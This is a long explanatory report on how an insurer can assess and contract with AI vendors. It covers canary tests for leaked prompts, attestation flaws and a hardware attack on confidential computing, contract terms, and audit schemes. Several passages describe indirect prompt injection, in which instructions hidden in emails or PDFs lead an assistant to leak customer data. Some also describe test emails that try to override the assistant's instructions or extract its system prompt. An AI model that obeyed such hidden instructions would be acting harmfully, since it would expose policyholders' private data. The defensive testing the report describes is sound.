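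Storing only web addresses can still expose private information. An email to the insurer may contain a private link to a medical report, and anyone with the link may be able to read the report. As a precaution, Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised users of three of them to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

### How much the study establishes

Dragos sells security products, and alarming results about other companies' security may help it find customers. But the main findings don't rest on Dragos's word alone. Together, Phala, Novita and MiniMax all confirmed problems they had good commercial reasons to deny, and OpenRouter removed providers that it presumably earned money from.

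The study is much weaker as a measure of how common the problem is. Its two million prompts went to a limited set of services, and one compromised provider can account for hundreds of stolen keys. A buyer can't use the results to estimate the probability that a particular vendor will lose its data.

The method also detects only people who use what they steal. It misses a thief who reads a prompt for business secrets and ignores the AWS key, or who recognises the key as a decoy. A provider that stores every prompt despite its promise will pass the test as long as nobody uses anything from the stored copies. The study can therefore reveal a broken promise but cannot confirm that a provider kept its word.

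Moore advises customers to run models on their own hardware if they can afford it, and otherwise to buy directly from the company that provides the model. For those who need a router, Moore recommends choosing the providers behind it themselves and avoiding marketplaces of resellers. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list for self-hosting costs $6,950, about 3% of what the insurer pays for its assistant in a year. But the insurer would also need people to run the machine, and would have to find out whether a model that fits on it detects malicious email as well as the current one does. Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

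### Running a canary test

A customer can use the same method on a small scale. The insurer would write invented emails, each containing one AWS key to an empty account and one unique web address, and record which secrets went into each email, when the email was sent and by what route. The account needs logging, an alarm that reaches the security team even at night, and permissions so narrow that a thief can't run up a bill. Before starting, the insurer should test the alarm by using one of the keys.

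The emails belong in several groups, because a single group can't show where a leak happened.

| Group | Where the emails go | What use of a key would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Full service | Through the mail server to the assistant | A leak anywhere from the mail server to the last company in the chain |
| Router | From a separate account, through the router to the inference provider | A leak at the router, the provider or beyond |
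| Direct | From a separate account, straight to the same provider | A leak at the provider or beyond |
| Control | To a mailbox that the assistant does not read | A leak in the insurer's own mail system |
| Unsent | Nowhere | A leak where the insurer creates or stores the secrets |

If someone uses keys from the router group but none from the direct group, that suggests the router is responsible, though if only a few keys are used, the difference could be chance.

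Timing matters more than the total number of emails. The attacker in the largest theft copied requests only during short periods, so 300 canaries sent on one afternoon could easily have missed them. Sending one canary email an hour would cost the insurer less than $600 a year. An attacker who copied all traffic for two hours would then collect two canaries. If each key independently had a 50% chance of being tried, the chance of at least one alarm would be 1 − 0.5², or 75%.

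When an alarm goes off, the strength of the evidence depends on the type of secret. No ordinary program has a reason to log in with a stranger's AWS key, although a few security tools test keys they find. The insurer should treat a used key as an incident, replace any real credentials that took the same route during that period, and contact the vendor. An opened web address is weaker evidence, because mail filters and security monitors open links automatically. If addresses in the control mailbox are opened just as often, the insurer's own filter is the likely cause.

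How long a system takes to open the address is another clue. One that opens it within seconds may only be processing the request, but one that opens it three weeks later must be working from a stored copy. That copy may belong to a thief, so even a late hit doesn't prove that the vendor broke its promise. When the insurer reports a hit, it can follow Dragos's example and reveal only the first few characters of the address. If someone at the vendor then opens the full address, the vendor or one of its suppliers has kept it.

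A lack of alarms is much harder to interpret. Let r be the share of canaries that somebody copies, and u the chance that a thief uses a copied key. If 300 canaries produce no alarm, the 95% upper bound on r × u is about 1%, by the same calculation as for 300 failed attacks. But if thieves try only one in ten of the keys they steal, r could still be as high as 10%. If they try none, the test gives no information about r. The insurer can therefore report that it found no evidence of theft, but not that the vendor deletes its prompts.

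### Private inference

Private inference is meant to provide the evidence about storage that a canary test can't. It relies on confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts part of a machine's memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. The protected part is called a trusted execution environment.

When the protected machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. A change to the software changes the fingerprint. In a process called hardware attestation, the hardware then signs a statement containing the fingerprint, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The statement normally also covers an encryption key that exists only inside the machine.

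The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the provider's published source code. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so only the protected machine can read it. Inside that machine, one program decrypts the prompt and passes it to the model, and the answer returns encrypted. Miller adds that public logs can keep the signed statements, so auditors can later check what was running on a particular day.

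A valid statement is good evidence that a genuine chip loaded exactly the published software. If that software has no function for storing prompts or sending them elsewhere, the customer has a technical reason to believe a zero-retention promise. But somebody has to read the code to confirm this, and the insurer probably has nobody who can. Volunteers do most of the checking, and Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, which was done in 2025 and covered a component that NEAR AI and Phala both use.

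Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already sell private inference. OpenAI introduced its version in September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of business customers in November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). It is an alpha release with no published price. Anthropic has published a paper on the technique. Its EFS scheme is a different technique that gives customers control of stored data, and the published description includes no way for them to verify what code is running. Most buyers therefore can't yet get private inference with the leading commercial models.

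### What attestation leaves open

In the autumn of 2026 attackers broke into two providers that specialise in private inference. One of them, Phala, was running its server in a mode meant for developers, which bypassed the protection. Miller thinks that proper use of the hardware would have stopped the attack. Someone had already reported a similar problem with Phala's software. A customer is protected only if its own software refuses to send a prompt whenever the attestation is missing or wrong, and the insurer should test this by giving that software an invalid attestation.

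NEAR AI's hardware worked, but the software running inside it was flawed. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a vulnerability in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, that let an attacker run code on one server. On November 8 the attacker could have watched requests being processed there, including confidential ones. According to Miller, NEAR AI had set no password on SGLang's administrative functions, and a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, let outside requests reach them. An attestation would have correctly identified this software even though it was flawed.

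The published code gave outsiders a chance to notice the missing password. A company called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had been reviewing each release and pointed it out in August, but missed the two flaws that combined with it to allow the break-in. The attacker could also read the published configuration, whereas with an ordinary hosted model, nobody outside the vendor could have found the missing password that way.

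Gateways can expose answers in a different way. Venice passes encrypted prompts to providers that run protected machines. The key for encrypting the answer travels outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites it each time. An insider at Venice, or an intruder in its systems, could substitute another key and read the answers. A researcher known as KTibow reported this in November. Four earlier reviews of the same code missed the flaw, as Miller, who wrote one of them, acknowledges.

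Someone with access to the machine can also attack its hardware. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a small circuit board that costs less than $200 to build and fits between the processor and a memory module. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief physical access. The board silently discards some of the data the processor writes to memory, so the processor later reads back an old value. The old value still decrypts correctly because these designs don't check whether encrypted data is current.

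On Intel's system, the researchers used this to read a protected machine's memory, although they showed that only in the default mode. They also overwrote the fingerprint used for attestation, which would let a machine under the attacker's control pass the customer's check. Few thieves on the internet could do this, but the people best placed to do it work for the company that houses the servers, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from that company as well. Private inference would protect the insurer well against a curious employee or a thief looking for old logs, but less well against a cloud host determined to read the insurer's email.

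Attestation also doesn't affect indirect prompt injection. A protected machine decrypts a stranger's email and gives it to the same model, which may follow an instruction hidden in an attached PDF. If the assistant then copies a customer's details into a ticket, the signature is still valid, the code still matches and the provider still has stored nothing.

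## Negotiating the contract

Where the insurer can't check on a vendor by technical means, it depends on the vendor's written promises and what the vendor must pay if it breaks them. Negotiations usually start from the vendor's standard terms. A customer that spends $240,000 a year can't expect to change all of them, so it should work out beforehand which changes would help after an incident.

### What the standard terms grant

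OpenAI's business customers accept its Services Agreement. According to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on the company's forum, one version took effect on May 31, 2025. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version January 1, 2026. Both versions have the same limit on liability and the same duty to arbitrate disputes. OpenAI (2025) sets out its duties for personal data in a separate data processing addendum, which also took effect on January 1, 2026.

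Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover its business products in general, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates them to June 17, 2025. Anthropic's undated *Data Processing Addendum* covers security and personal data.

| Clause | OpenAI, agreement of May 2025 and addendum of January 2026 | Anthropic, terms of June 2025 and undated addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Follows its published measures, which it may update | Reasonable measures, including yearly penetration tests by outsiders |
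| Liability | Up to the fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same |
| Audit | Audit reports once a year; an inspection at the customer's expense where data protection law requires one | Audit reports on request; an audit at the customer's expense, normally once in 12 months |
| New sub-processors | 30 days to object, after which either side may end the contract if they find no solution | 15 days to object, after which silence counts as consent |
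| Changes to the service | Notice if an update materially reduces what the service can do | No notice period for a changed model |
| Breach of personal data | Notice "without undue delay" | Notice within 48 hours |
| End of contract | Return or deletion of personal data, with all content deleted within 30 days | Return on request, and deletion within 30 days |

The security promises cover ordinary computer security. Anthropic lists multi-factor login, encryption and logs of what its staff do, but no measure against hidden instructions. It could therefore do everything on the list even if a model followed instructions in a malicious email. If OpenAI materially weakens its security measures, the customer may end the contract, but only within five business days of the update, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to announce the update.

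Vendors accept much less liability for new features that are still in beta. OpenAI accepts none for beta services, which it defines to include anything labelled alpha or preview. This exclusion applies to its private inference, unless the customers testing it negotiated other terms. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for beta services at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

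A customer that buys Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud also needs to read the cloud company's terms, because Anthropic takes no responsibility for those platforms. Google's terms can be more generous about notice of changes. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, captured in October 2026, lists 12 months' notice of changes that would break a customer's connection to an API. But a new version of a model can behave differently without breaking the connection, so this notice may not cover the change that matters most to the insurer.

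### Who answers for a hidden instruction

Neither company's main agreement mentions prompt injection, but the general clauses determine who pays for the damage it causes. OpenAI defines input as whatever the customer or its users submit, and makes the customer responsible for all of it. The insurer submits the stranger's email, so the instruction hidden in it appears to count as the insurer's input. The customer is also solely responsible for how it uses the output.

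The indemnities make this worse. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs when an outsider sues. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the assistant leak a policyholder's medical details, and the policyholder sues OpenAI. If the claim relates to the insurer's content or application, the insurer has to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, and the cap on liability doesn't apply. OpenAI's indemnity to the insurer covers intellectual property claims, not leaks. Anthropic asks for a similar indemnity for customers' inputs, except to the extent that its own breach of the agreement or violation of law caused the claim.

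The terms for agents are more explicit. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make the customer responsible for the actions that agentic features take on its behalf and for supervising them. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*, a blog post from a company that sells reviews of AI vendors, gives further examples, including the software company Docker, which disclaims liability for any action that an AI agent takes.

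*AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, illustrates the dispute over liability with the example of a vendor whose AI coding tool introduces a security flaw. The customer argues that the vendor should be as liable as it would be for a human programmer's mistake. The vendor replies that the model's output is probabilistic and depends partly on the customer's own input and use, and that the fee is too small to cover unlimited liability.

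The vendor's argument has some merit for prompt injection. If David C is right that nobody can fully fix the problem, an honest vendor can't promise that every attack will fail. The customer also decides what the assistant can reach, so an insurer that left the search tool on would have contributed to its own loss. But only the vendor can train the model, run the filters and fix a weakness that an outsider has reported.

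A contract can divide responsibility along the same lines. The vendor would be responsible for a filter it had switched off or a reported attack it had not addressed, and the customer would be responsible for the permissions it had granted. National Law Review suggests a similar approach to inaccurate outputs, in which a vendor that refuses to indemnify the customer may still agree to detect errors or involve a person.

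### Recovering a $3 million loss

Google's and Microsoft's standard terms have also long limited liability for paid cloud services to about a year's fees. For the insurer, that is $240,000, or 8% of the loss if an incident costs it $3 million. Because the limit is based only on fees already paid, if the insurer pays monthly and the loss occurs after three months, it can recover at most $60,000, or 2%.

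To recover anything, the insurer has to show that the vendor broke a promise. If the vendor ran every control it had listed and an attacker still manipulated the model, the insurer may recover nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic also send disputes to arbitration and rule out class actions, so customers harmed by the same flaw would generally have to bring separate claims.

Contracts also distinguish direct losses, such as investigators' fees, from indirect ones, such as lost business. Suppose $1.2 million of the insurer's loss is direct and $1.8 million is indirect. Anthropic excludes indirect losses. OpenAI does too, except when it has breached its security or confidentiality duties. That exception would not increase what the insurer recovers, because the same cap applies and the insurer's direct losses alone are five times the cap.

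| Cap | Most the insurer can recover if indirect losses are excluded | Most it can recover if they count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × annual fees ($240,000) | $240,000 (8%) | $240,000 (8%) |
| 3 × ($720,000) | $720,000 (24%) | $720,000 (24%) |
| 5 × ($1.2 million) | $1.2 million (40%) | $1.2 million (40%) |
| 10 × ($2.4 million) | $1.2 million (40%) | $2.4 million (80%) |
| 12.5 × ($3 million) | $1.2 million (40%) | $3 million (100%) |

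The insurer should therefore negotiate the multiple first, because it gains nothing from a concession on indirect losses until the cap exceeds five times its fees.

A higher cap is worth less than it might appear from the table, because such losses are rare. If the chance of a $3 million loss for which the vendor is legally responsible is 1% a year, raising the cap from one to five times annual fees is worth 1% of $960,000, or $9,600 a year on average. The insurer might reasonably pay somewhat more than that to protect itself against a rare but very large loss, but it shouldn't give up much else in the contract.

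The vendor's risk is different because one flaw in the shared model could harm all its customers in the same week. If it has 1,000 customers like the insurer, it earns $240 million a year from them. That is the most it would owe them under a cap of one year's fees, but under a cap five times as high it could owe $1.2 billion, which would bankrupt many companies.

A product vendor that uses another company's model has even more reason to worry. Suppose it pays the model's developer $5 million a year under the standard terms. If a failure at the developer led all 1,000 customers to claim their $240,000, the vendor would owe $240 million and could recover at most $5 million from the developer.

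Insurance may not fill the gap. According to *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, an article by the law firm Honigman, the policies that technology vendors usually buy often exclude losses from a model's false output and from data disclosed through its output. A standard exclusion for generative AI also became available for general liability policies in 2026. The customer's own cyber policy may cover a data breach but not a model's poor performance, so it might cover leaked messages but not the cost of a malicious email that the assistant let through.

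Honigman recommends asking for the vendor's insurance certificate and confirming that the policy covers AI-related claims. It also warns that most vendors' liability caps apply to their indemnities. OpenAI and Anthropic exempt their indemnities for intellectual property claims from the cap, but a smaller product vendor may well not.

### How these terms compare with the market

In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack used data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, to compare AI vendors' contracts with those for online software in general. Mack is an affiliate of CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology.

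| Term | AI vendors | Online software in general |
|---|---|---|
| Limits the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Limits the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claims more rights to customers' data than the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts or their dates, so the small difference in liability caps could easily be chance. The figures also show only how many vendors cap their liability, not how high the caps are. Jones Walker, another law firm, repeats the 88% figure and adds that vendors often limit damages to monthly subscription fees, but that detail isn't in Mack's article.

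Other data suggest that a cap of one year's fees is ordinary for software. Common Paper, which supplies standard contracts, reports in its 2026 benchmark that 99% of agreements for online software set the cap as a multiple of fees, and 96% use a multiple of one. Companies that use standard contracts may negotiate less than others, so large customers probably get higher caps more often than these figures suggest. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) avoids part of this problem by using 289 negotiated agreements as its measure of the market, alongside 880 vendor forms and 117 customer forms, but it predates the spread of hosted models.

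The two large developers do better than Mack's averages on several points. OpenAI promises that its services will materially match their documentation. Anthropic commits to complying with the laws that apply to providing its service. Neither trains on business customers' content unless the customer agrees. The survey's poor figures may therefore reflect the large developers' terms less than those of the many smaller companies that sell products built on their models. The insurer's contract is with one of these smaller companies.

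The market for AI-specific clauses is less settled. TermScout scores ordinary contract terms against thousands of agreements, but its *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains that it leaves AI clauses out because no benchmark exists yet. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that experienced buyers are pushing for audit rights and promises about performance. Vendors resist some of these demands, but their position is slowly shifting. A customer without its own lawyers for this work could start from the pro-buyer provisions that Business Law Today (2024) recommends.

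### Why an audit right stops at the product vendor

The insurer may win the right to inspect its product vendor but still have no right to inspect the company that runs the model. *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing*, a briefing from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes this as a common limitation in products that combine several companies' services.

The insurer has a contract with the product vendor, which has a separate one with the inference provider. A contract normally binds only the companies that signed it, and OpenAI expressly rules out rights for anyone else. The product vendor can't pass on a right it never obtained. If it accepted standard terms, it gets a yearly set of audit reports and a narrow right to inspect how the inference provider handles personal data.

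The product vendor may not be free to share the reports with the insurer. OpenAI treats them as confidential, and a recipient may show them only to its own affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need them. The insurer is the vendor's customer and fits none of these categories, so sharing the reports with it would require OpenAI's permission.

Loeb & Loeb suggest two fallbacks. The product vendor can promise to make good-faith efforts to use its own audit rights against its suppliers, or it can supply whatever reports the model provider makes available. The insurer can also ask the model provider directly for its reports under a confidentiality agreement.

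Even a full right to audit under these terms would leave out much of what the insurer wants to know. Anthropic limits audits to its data protection duties and the controls that support them, and both sides must first agree on the scope and date. An auditor could check who had access to the insurer's emails, but would have no clear right to test how often a hidden instruction works. Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026) warns company boards that limited audit rights and restricted access to logs can leave a business unable to prove its compliance when a regulator asks.

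### Permission to test

The 300-email test described earlier could breach a standard contract. OpenAI forbids customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations" or trying to discover the service's underlying components. A test email that tries to make the assistant ignore its instructions arguably breaks the first rule, and one that asks for the hidden system prompt may break the second. OpenAI may suspend a customer that breaks these rules, and the customer can no longer rely on the contract's exclusion of indirect losses. Anthropic bans reverse engineering and may suspend access if it reasonably believes that someone is attacking its service.

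The insurer needs written permission for the test that names the accounts, the dates, the kinds of attack and a person at the vendor to call if an automatic system blocks it. The permission should also let the insurer share the results with its regulator and advisers. The product vendor can't authorise a test of another company's systems, so it must get matching permission from the router and the inference provider. If they refuse, the product vendor could run the insurer's test emails itself and return the complete results. A summary of an ordinary penetration test, which Anthropic provides on request, is a much weaker substitute because it may not cover hidden instructions.

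### Notices, logs and leaving

When each contract in a chain of vendors allows 48 hours for notice of a breach, the customer at the end may wait much longer. If the inference provider, the router and the product vendor each take the full 48 hours to tell the next company, the insurer will hear six days after the provider learned of the breach, and will have sent another 60,000 emails in the meantime.

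The notice period also starts later than customers might expect. Anthropic counts from when it becomes aware of a breach affecting the customer's personal data, not from the first sign of an intruder. Fireworks warned Uber three days after noticing the misuse but two days after the attacker reached Uber's data, so it could have met a 48-hour deadline with the same wording. Neither developer's clause clearly covers a stolen search token or a newly found way to mislead the model if no personal data has yet leaked.

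Early notices are often wrong, which is one reason vendors avoid promising them. Vendors also worry that a customer will use a notice against them in a lawsuit. Anthropic addresses this worry by stating that a notice isn't an admission of fault. The insurer can offer the same wording in exchange for earlier warnings, and would give up almost nothing by doing so.

Customers can miss notices about new sub-processors. OpenAI may announce one in a blog post, and it emails only customers who have signed up for notices. A new model can also come with its own terms. *Addendum Claude* (2026), from the German software company BRYTER, adds data protection terms for customers who use Claude inside one of BRYTER's products. The contract should name the security team's shared mailbox as the address for all such notices.

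Standard terms give customers little access to the vendor's logs. Anthropic records its employees' access to systems and keeps security logs for "appropriate timeframes", but doesn't promise to show them to customers. If the insurer asks for more, its request has to be compatible with zero retention. It could ask the vendor to log the time of each request, the model version, the filter results and the tools used, but not the text of the email.

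Leaving a multi-year commitment early can be expensive. Under OpenAI's terms, any unpaid minimum commitment becomes due at once unless the customer ends the contract for cause. An insurer that left after the first year of a three-year commitment could owe $480,000. It should negotiate a contract that defines weaker security or an unacceptable sub-processor as cause.

The vendor may also end the contract. Anthropic can do so for any reason with 30 days' notice, and it can suspend service without liability, for instance if one of its own suppliers stops serving it. Thirty days is little time to find, test and install a replacement for a system that reads 10,000 emails a day.

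### Requests and fallbacks

These are reasonable opening positions for a customer like the insurer, though a much larger one could ask for more.

| Clause | Stronger request | Realistic fallback | Why vendors resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security duties | Named controls, including injection filters, that the vendor may not weaken | Notice of weaker controls and 30 days to leave with a refund | One set of controls serves all customers and changes often |
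| Hidden instructions | The vendor pays when its product exceeds the permissions the customer set | Deadlines for repairing reported attacks, plus test results for each version | Nobody can guarantee resistance |
| Liability cap | Ten times annual fees for security failures, including indirect losses | Two or three times annual fees | One flaw could bring claims from every customer |
| Audit | Inspection of the vendor and the company that runs the model | Reports from both and written answers to questions | Visits cost staff time and may expose other customers' data |
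| Testing | Standing permission for named accounts | Two agreed test periods a year | A test can look like an attack |
| Sub-processors | No new company gets the text without consent | Email notice 30 days ahead and a right to leave | One customer could block a change for everyone |
| Model changes | 60 days' notice, with the old version still available | Notice on the day and the version's name in every answer | Old versions cost money and may keep old weaknesses |
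| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion | 48 hours after confirmation, but at once for stolen credentials | Early reports are unreliable |
| Logs | Complete records of the customer's requests and of staff access | A daily export of basic records, which the vendor preserves after an incident | Logs may reveal how the filters work |
| Exit | Six months of continued service and help with moving | 90 days at the same price | The vendor may have to withdraw a model quickly |

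The notice period for model changes needs an exception for urgent security repairs. Without one, the insurer could be asking the vendor to leave a known weakness in place for 60 days.

With limited bargaining power, the insurer should start with the requests that cost the vendor least, such as permission to test, a shared mailbox for notices and immediate warning of stolen credentials. Each could prevent some of the $3 million loss. A cap on the vendor's liability of three times annual fees would still leave the insurer to bear at least $2.28 million.

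The insurer also has to put any concessions it wins in the right document. OpenAI ranks the signed order form above its other terms and ignores any conditions a customer prints on a purchase order. A signed order form also protects the customer from most later changes to the agreement. However, OpenAI's separate service terms are written to prevail over the customer's agreement, so the order form should expressly override them. Anthropic's service terms also prevail over its main terms, and they let Anthropic designate models whose text it may keep despite a promise of zero retention. If the insurer wants to exclude that clause, an amendment signed by both sides should name it.

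### Where the law sets the terms

Financial companies in the European Union are in a stronger position, because the law requires some of these clauses. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025 and covers most insurers. Article 28 requires covered companies to keep a register of their technology contracts and plan their exit from services that support critical or important functions. Article 29 requires them to consider, before signing, whether they would depend too heavily on one supplier and what risks a long chain of subcontractors would add.

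Article 30 requires every contract for technology services to cover, among other things, where the supplier will process data, the return of that data when the contract ends, and help during an incident at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand. For a critical or important function, the supplier must also report developments that could seriously affect the service, take part in certain security tests, accept unrestricted inspection and audit, and continue the service for an adequate transition period. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the two sides may agree on another form of assurance. A supplementary regulation from 2025 extends access and audit rights to cover subcontractors that support a critical or important function.

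These rules would particularly help an EU insurer with the audit problem. An inspection once a year, or one whose scope the vendor must first approve, is hard to call unrestricted, so the standard terms would probably need a separate addendum for financial customers. But Article 30 sets no minimum liability and has no specific provision on hidden instructions, so the insurer would still have to negotiate both.

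The EU's AI Act gives the insurer less help. Article 25 requires companies that supply components for a high-risk AI system to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's maker needs. Filtering email isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, though an assistant that set prices for life or health insurance would be covered. The rules on high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, by up to 16 months for most listed uses. Article 53, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on them. The product vendor would receive this documentation, and the insurer would have to ask for it.

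An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office directed US federal agencies to include terms in their AI contracts that bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available models on an agency's non-public data without its consent, and that protect the agency from becoming locked in to one vendor. Private companies do not get these terms automatically, and neither does an agency that accepts a vendor's standard form. OpenAI, for example, gives government customers the same rights as other customers except where the law forbids it.

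## What certificates, audits and regulators can establish

Inspecting a vendor is expensive, so most customers instead read an assurance report, in which an outside auditor reports on the vendor's controls (the procedures and technical measures that protect the service). Software companies usually offer a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

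### Reading an assurance report

Suppose the insurer's product vendor sends a SOC 2 report. The auditor's opinion covers only the system that the vendor describes later in the report, so the insurer should read that description first. SOC 2 has five categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), and only security is required. This vendor chose only security, so the auditor had no reason to examine whether the assistant stays online or classifies email correctly.

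The insurer also needs to check the dates. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single day, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year. This report is a Type 2 covering the year to June 30, 2026. If the vendor switched to a new model in September, the auditor never examined it. Vendors often cover such a gap with a bridge letter stating that nothing important has changed, but they write it themselves.

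Most of the remaining pages list the controls, how the auditor tested each one and the result. The auditor tests some controls only by asking an employee, and others by reading a document, looking at a setting or repeating the procedure. If the control is "the company filters untrusted input" and the auditor tested it by reading the filtering policy, the insurer has learned only that a policy exists.

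Auditors usually test samples. Suppose a second engineer has to approve every software change, and the auditor checks 25 of the year's 400 changes and finds that all 25 were approved. The calculation used for the insurer's 300 test emails gives a 95% upper bound of about 11% on the share of unapproved changes, or more than 40 of the 400.

When a control has failed, the auditor records an exception. Suppose two of 25 departed employees in the sample kept their access a week too long. If 150 people left that year, the same rate would mean 12 late removals. The auditor may still give a clean opinion if other controls limit the harm, so the insurer should read the exceptions even then. A report with no exceptions isn't always better, because the vendor writes its own list of controls and may have chosen easy ones.

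The vendor can also leave its suppliers out of the audit. Under the carve-out method, the auditor does not test a supplier's controls, and the vendor only lists the controls it expects the supplier to have. The insurer's vendor has carved out the inference provider and the cloud host, and it doesn't mention the testing company that holds 9,000 of the insurer's emails.

Finally, the report lists duties for the customer, which accountants call complementary user entity controls. The vendor's controls protect the customer only if the customer carries out these duties. One duty here is to restrict and review access tokens. Until the insurer drew its map, an unknown company was using a search token to reach 40,000 messages, and the insurer would not have learned this from a clean opinion about the vendor.

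### SOC 2 and three alternatives

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires a company to assess its risks, decide how to treat them and keep records. A company could decide that some risk of prompt injection is acceptable, document its reasons and still earn a certificate. Buyers should ask which products the certificate covers and ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company uses and explains why it left others out.

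The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls for AI. Vendors can publish their own answers to the matrix's questionnaire, so a buyer needs to find out whether anyone outside the vendor checked them.

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. It requires a penetration test, in which hired testers attack the service. However, its 2022 guidance for these tests predates ChatGPT and concentrates on conventional attacks. The federal control on input validation covers things such as character sets, lengths and acceptable values. A hidden instruction is ordinary text, so it would pass these checks. In 2025 the government began introducing a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated evidence. Private companies can see which services are authorised but usually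 not the detailed findings.

| Scheme | Who examines what | How often | Resistance to untrusted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm examines controls that the vendor has chosen | Usually yearly | No required test; the auditor checks a filter only if the vendor lists one |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body examines how the company manages AI | Every three years, with smaller yearly audits | The auditor checks the process for handling the risk |
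| AI Controls Matrix | The vendor itself or an outside assessor examines AI security controls | Independent audits at least yearly | Regular attack exercises, but no pass mark |
| FedRAMP | An accredited assessor examines a cloud service against federal controls | Yearly, with monthly reports on the traditional route | Penetration test, mainly of conventional weaknesses |

None of these schemes sets a maximum attack success rate, and a buyer will learn more about success rates from the attack figures vendors publish. Certificates are better evidence about ordinary security failures, such as stolen credentials and forgotten keys. These caused most of the damage to Fireworks' customers, and auditors have long experience looking for them.

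### One control on input handling

The matrix's control AIS-09 requires an organisation to "validate, filter, modify or block" hostile input in line with its own policies and the law. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) gives auditors six steps for checking how a customer applies the control. An auditor would therefore ask the insurer for evidence of how it handles email itself, whatever the vendor does.

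| What the auditor checks | Evidence that would satisfy the step | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A policy on hostile input for this particular use | A document that covers instructions hidden in emails and PDFs and names who responds | Whether the assistant follows such instructions |
| Defences suited to the likely attacks | Filter settings, and a demonstration that stops a PDF with white text | How the filter handles attacks outside the demonstration |
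| Regular attack exercises | Records of the 300 trials and the skilled tester's two days | What a better-funded attacker could do |
| Improvements after each exercise | A ticket for the PDF text that worked six times in ten, with a successful retest | Whether a reworded version works |
| Measurements of effectiveness | Monthly counts of blocked emails and success rates for each attack text | How many real attacks nobody noticed |
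| Periodic review | Dated minutes, including a review after the last model change | What has changed since |

An organisation can satisfy all six steps and still have weak defences. Suppose one company's exercises cut its attack success rate from 40% to 20%, and another's cut it from 2% to 1%. Both have tested and improved their defences, but an attacker's email is 20 times as likely to work at the first company.

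The insurer also can't produce some of the most useful evidence, such as the tokens the vendor's server creates when it encodes a role tag typed by a stranger. An auditor with access to the server could send one forged tag and look at the tokens, which might take a few minutes. The guidelines tell auditors to confirm that a customer doesn't rely solely on its provider's audits, but only an examination inside the provider can give direct evidence on this question.

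### Who could carry out an inspection

Suppose an audit of the product vendor costs the insurer $60,000, a quarter of what it pays the vendor each year, and includes three days at the vendor's offices. If all 1,000 of the vendor's customers ran the same audit, the vendor would have about 12 auditors in its offices every working day.

In a shared audit, a group of customers appoints one auditor and agrees on the questions. Fifty customers could split a more thorough $200,000 audit for $4,000 each, but each customer would get less attention. The group would probably agree to examine the vendor's filters, for instance, but not the insurer's search token. EU rules allow financial companies to share audits of their suppliers. For certain simulated attacks that the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires, a supplier can also agree to one test for several customers if separate tests might harm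 its other customers.

| Inspector | Access | Cost to the customer | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own auditor | What the contract allows, including the customer's own settings | The full fee, $60,000 in this example | Weeks, once both sides agree on scope and date |
| A shared auditor | Systems that all the customers use | A share of the fee, $4,000 in this example | Months for the first audit, because the group has to form and agree |
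| A public authority | Premises and records, under legal powers | No direct charge | Usually months or longer, and only for suppliers it oversees |

### The powers of financial supervisors

Articles 31 to 44 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act let the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. In *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), one of the three, explains how they chose the first group. They collected the registers in which financial companies list their technology contracts, then assessed how much the financial system depends on each supplier and how easily customers could replace it. The suppliers could object before the final decision.

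One of the three authorities becomes each supplier's Lead Overseer. The European Union's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022) lets it demand information, investigate, inspect, and make recommendations on matters such as security updates, contract terms and subcontracting. Article 39 of the same regulation allows the Lead Overseer's inspectors to enter business premises and seal records.

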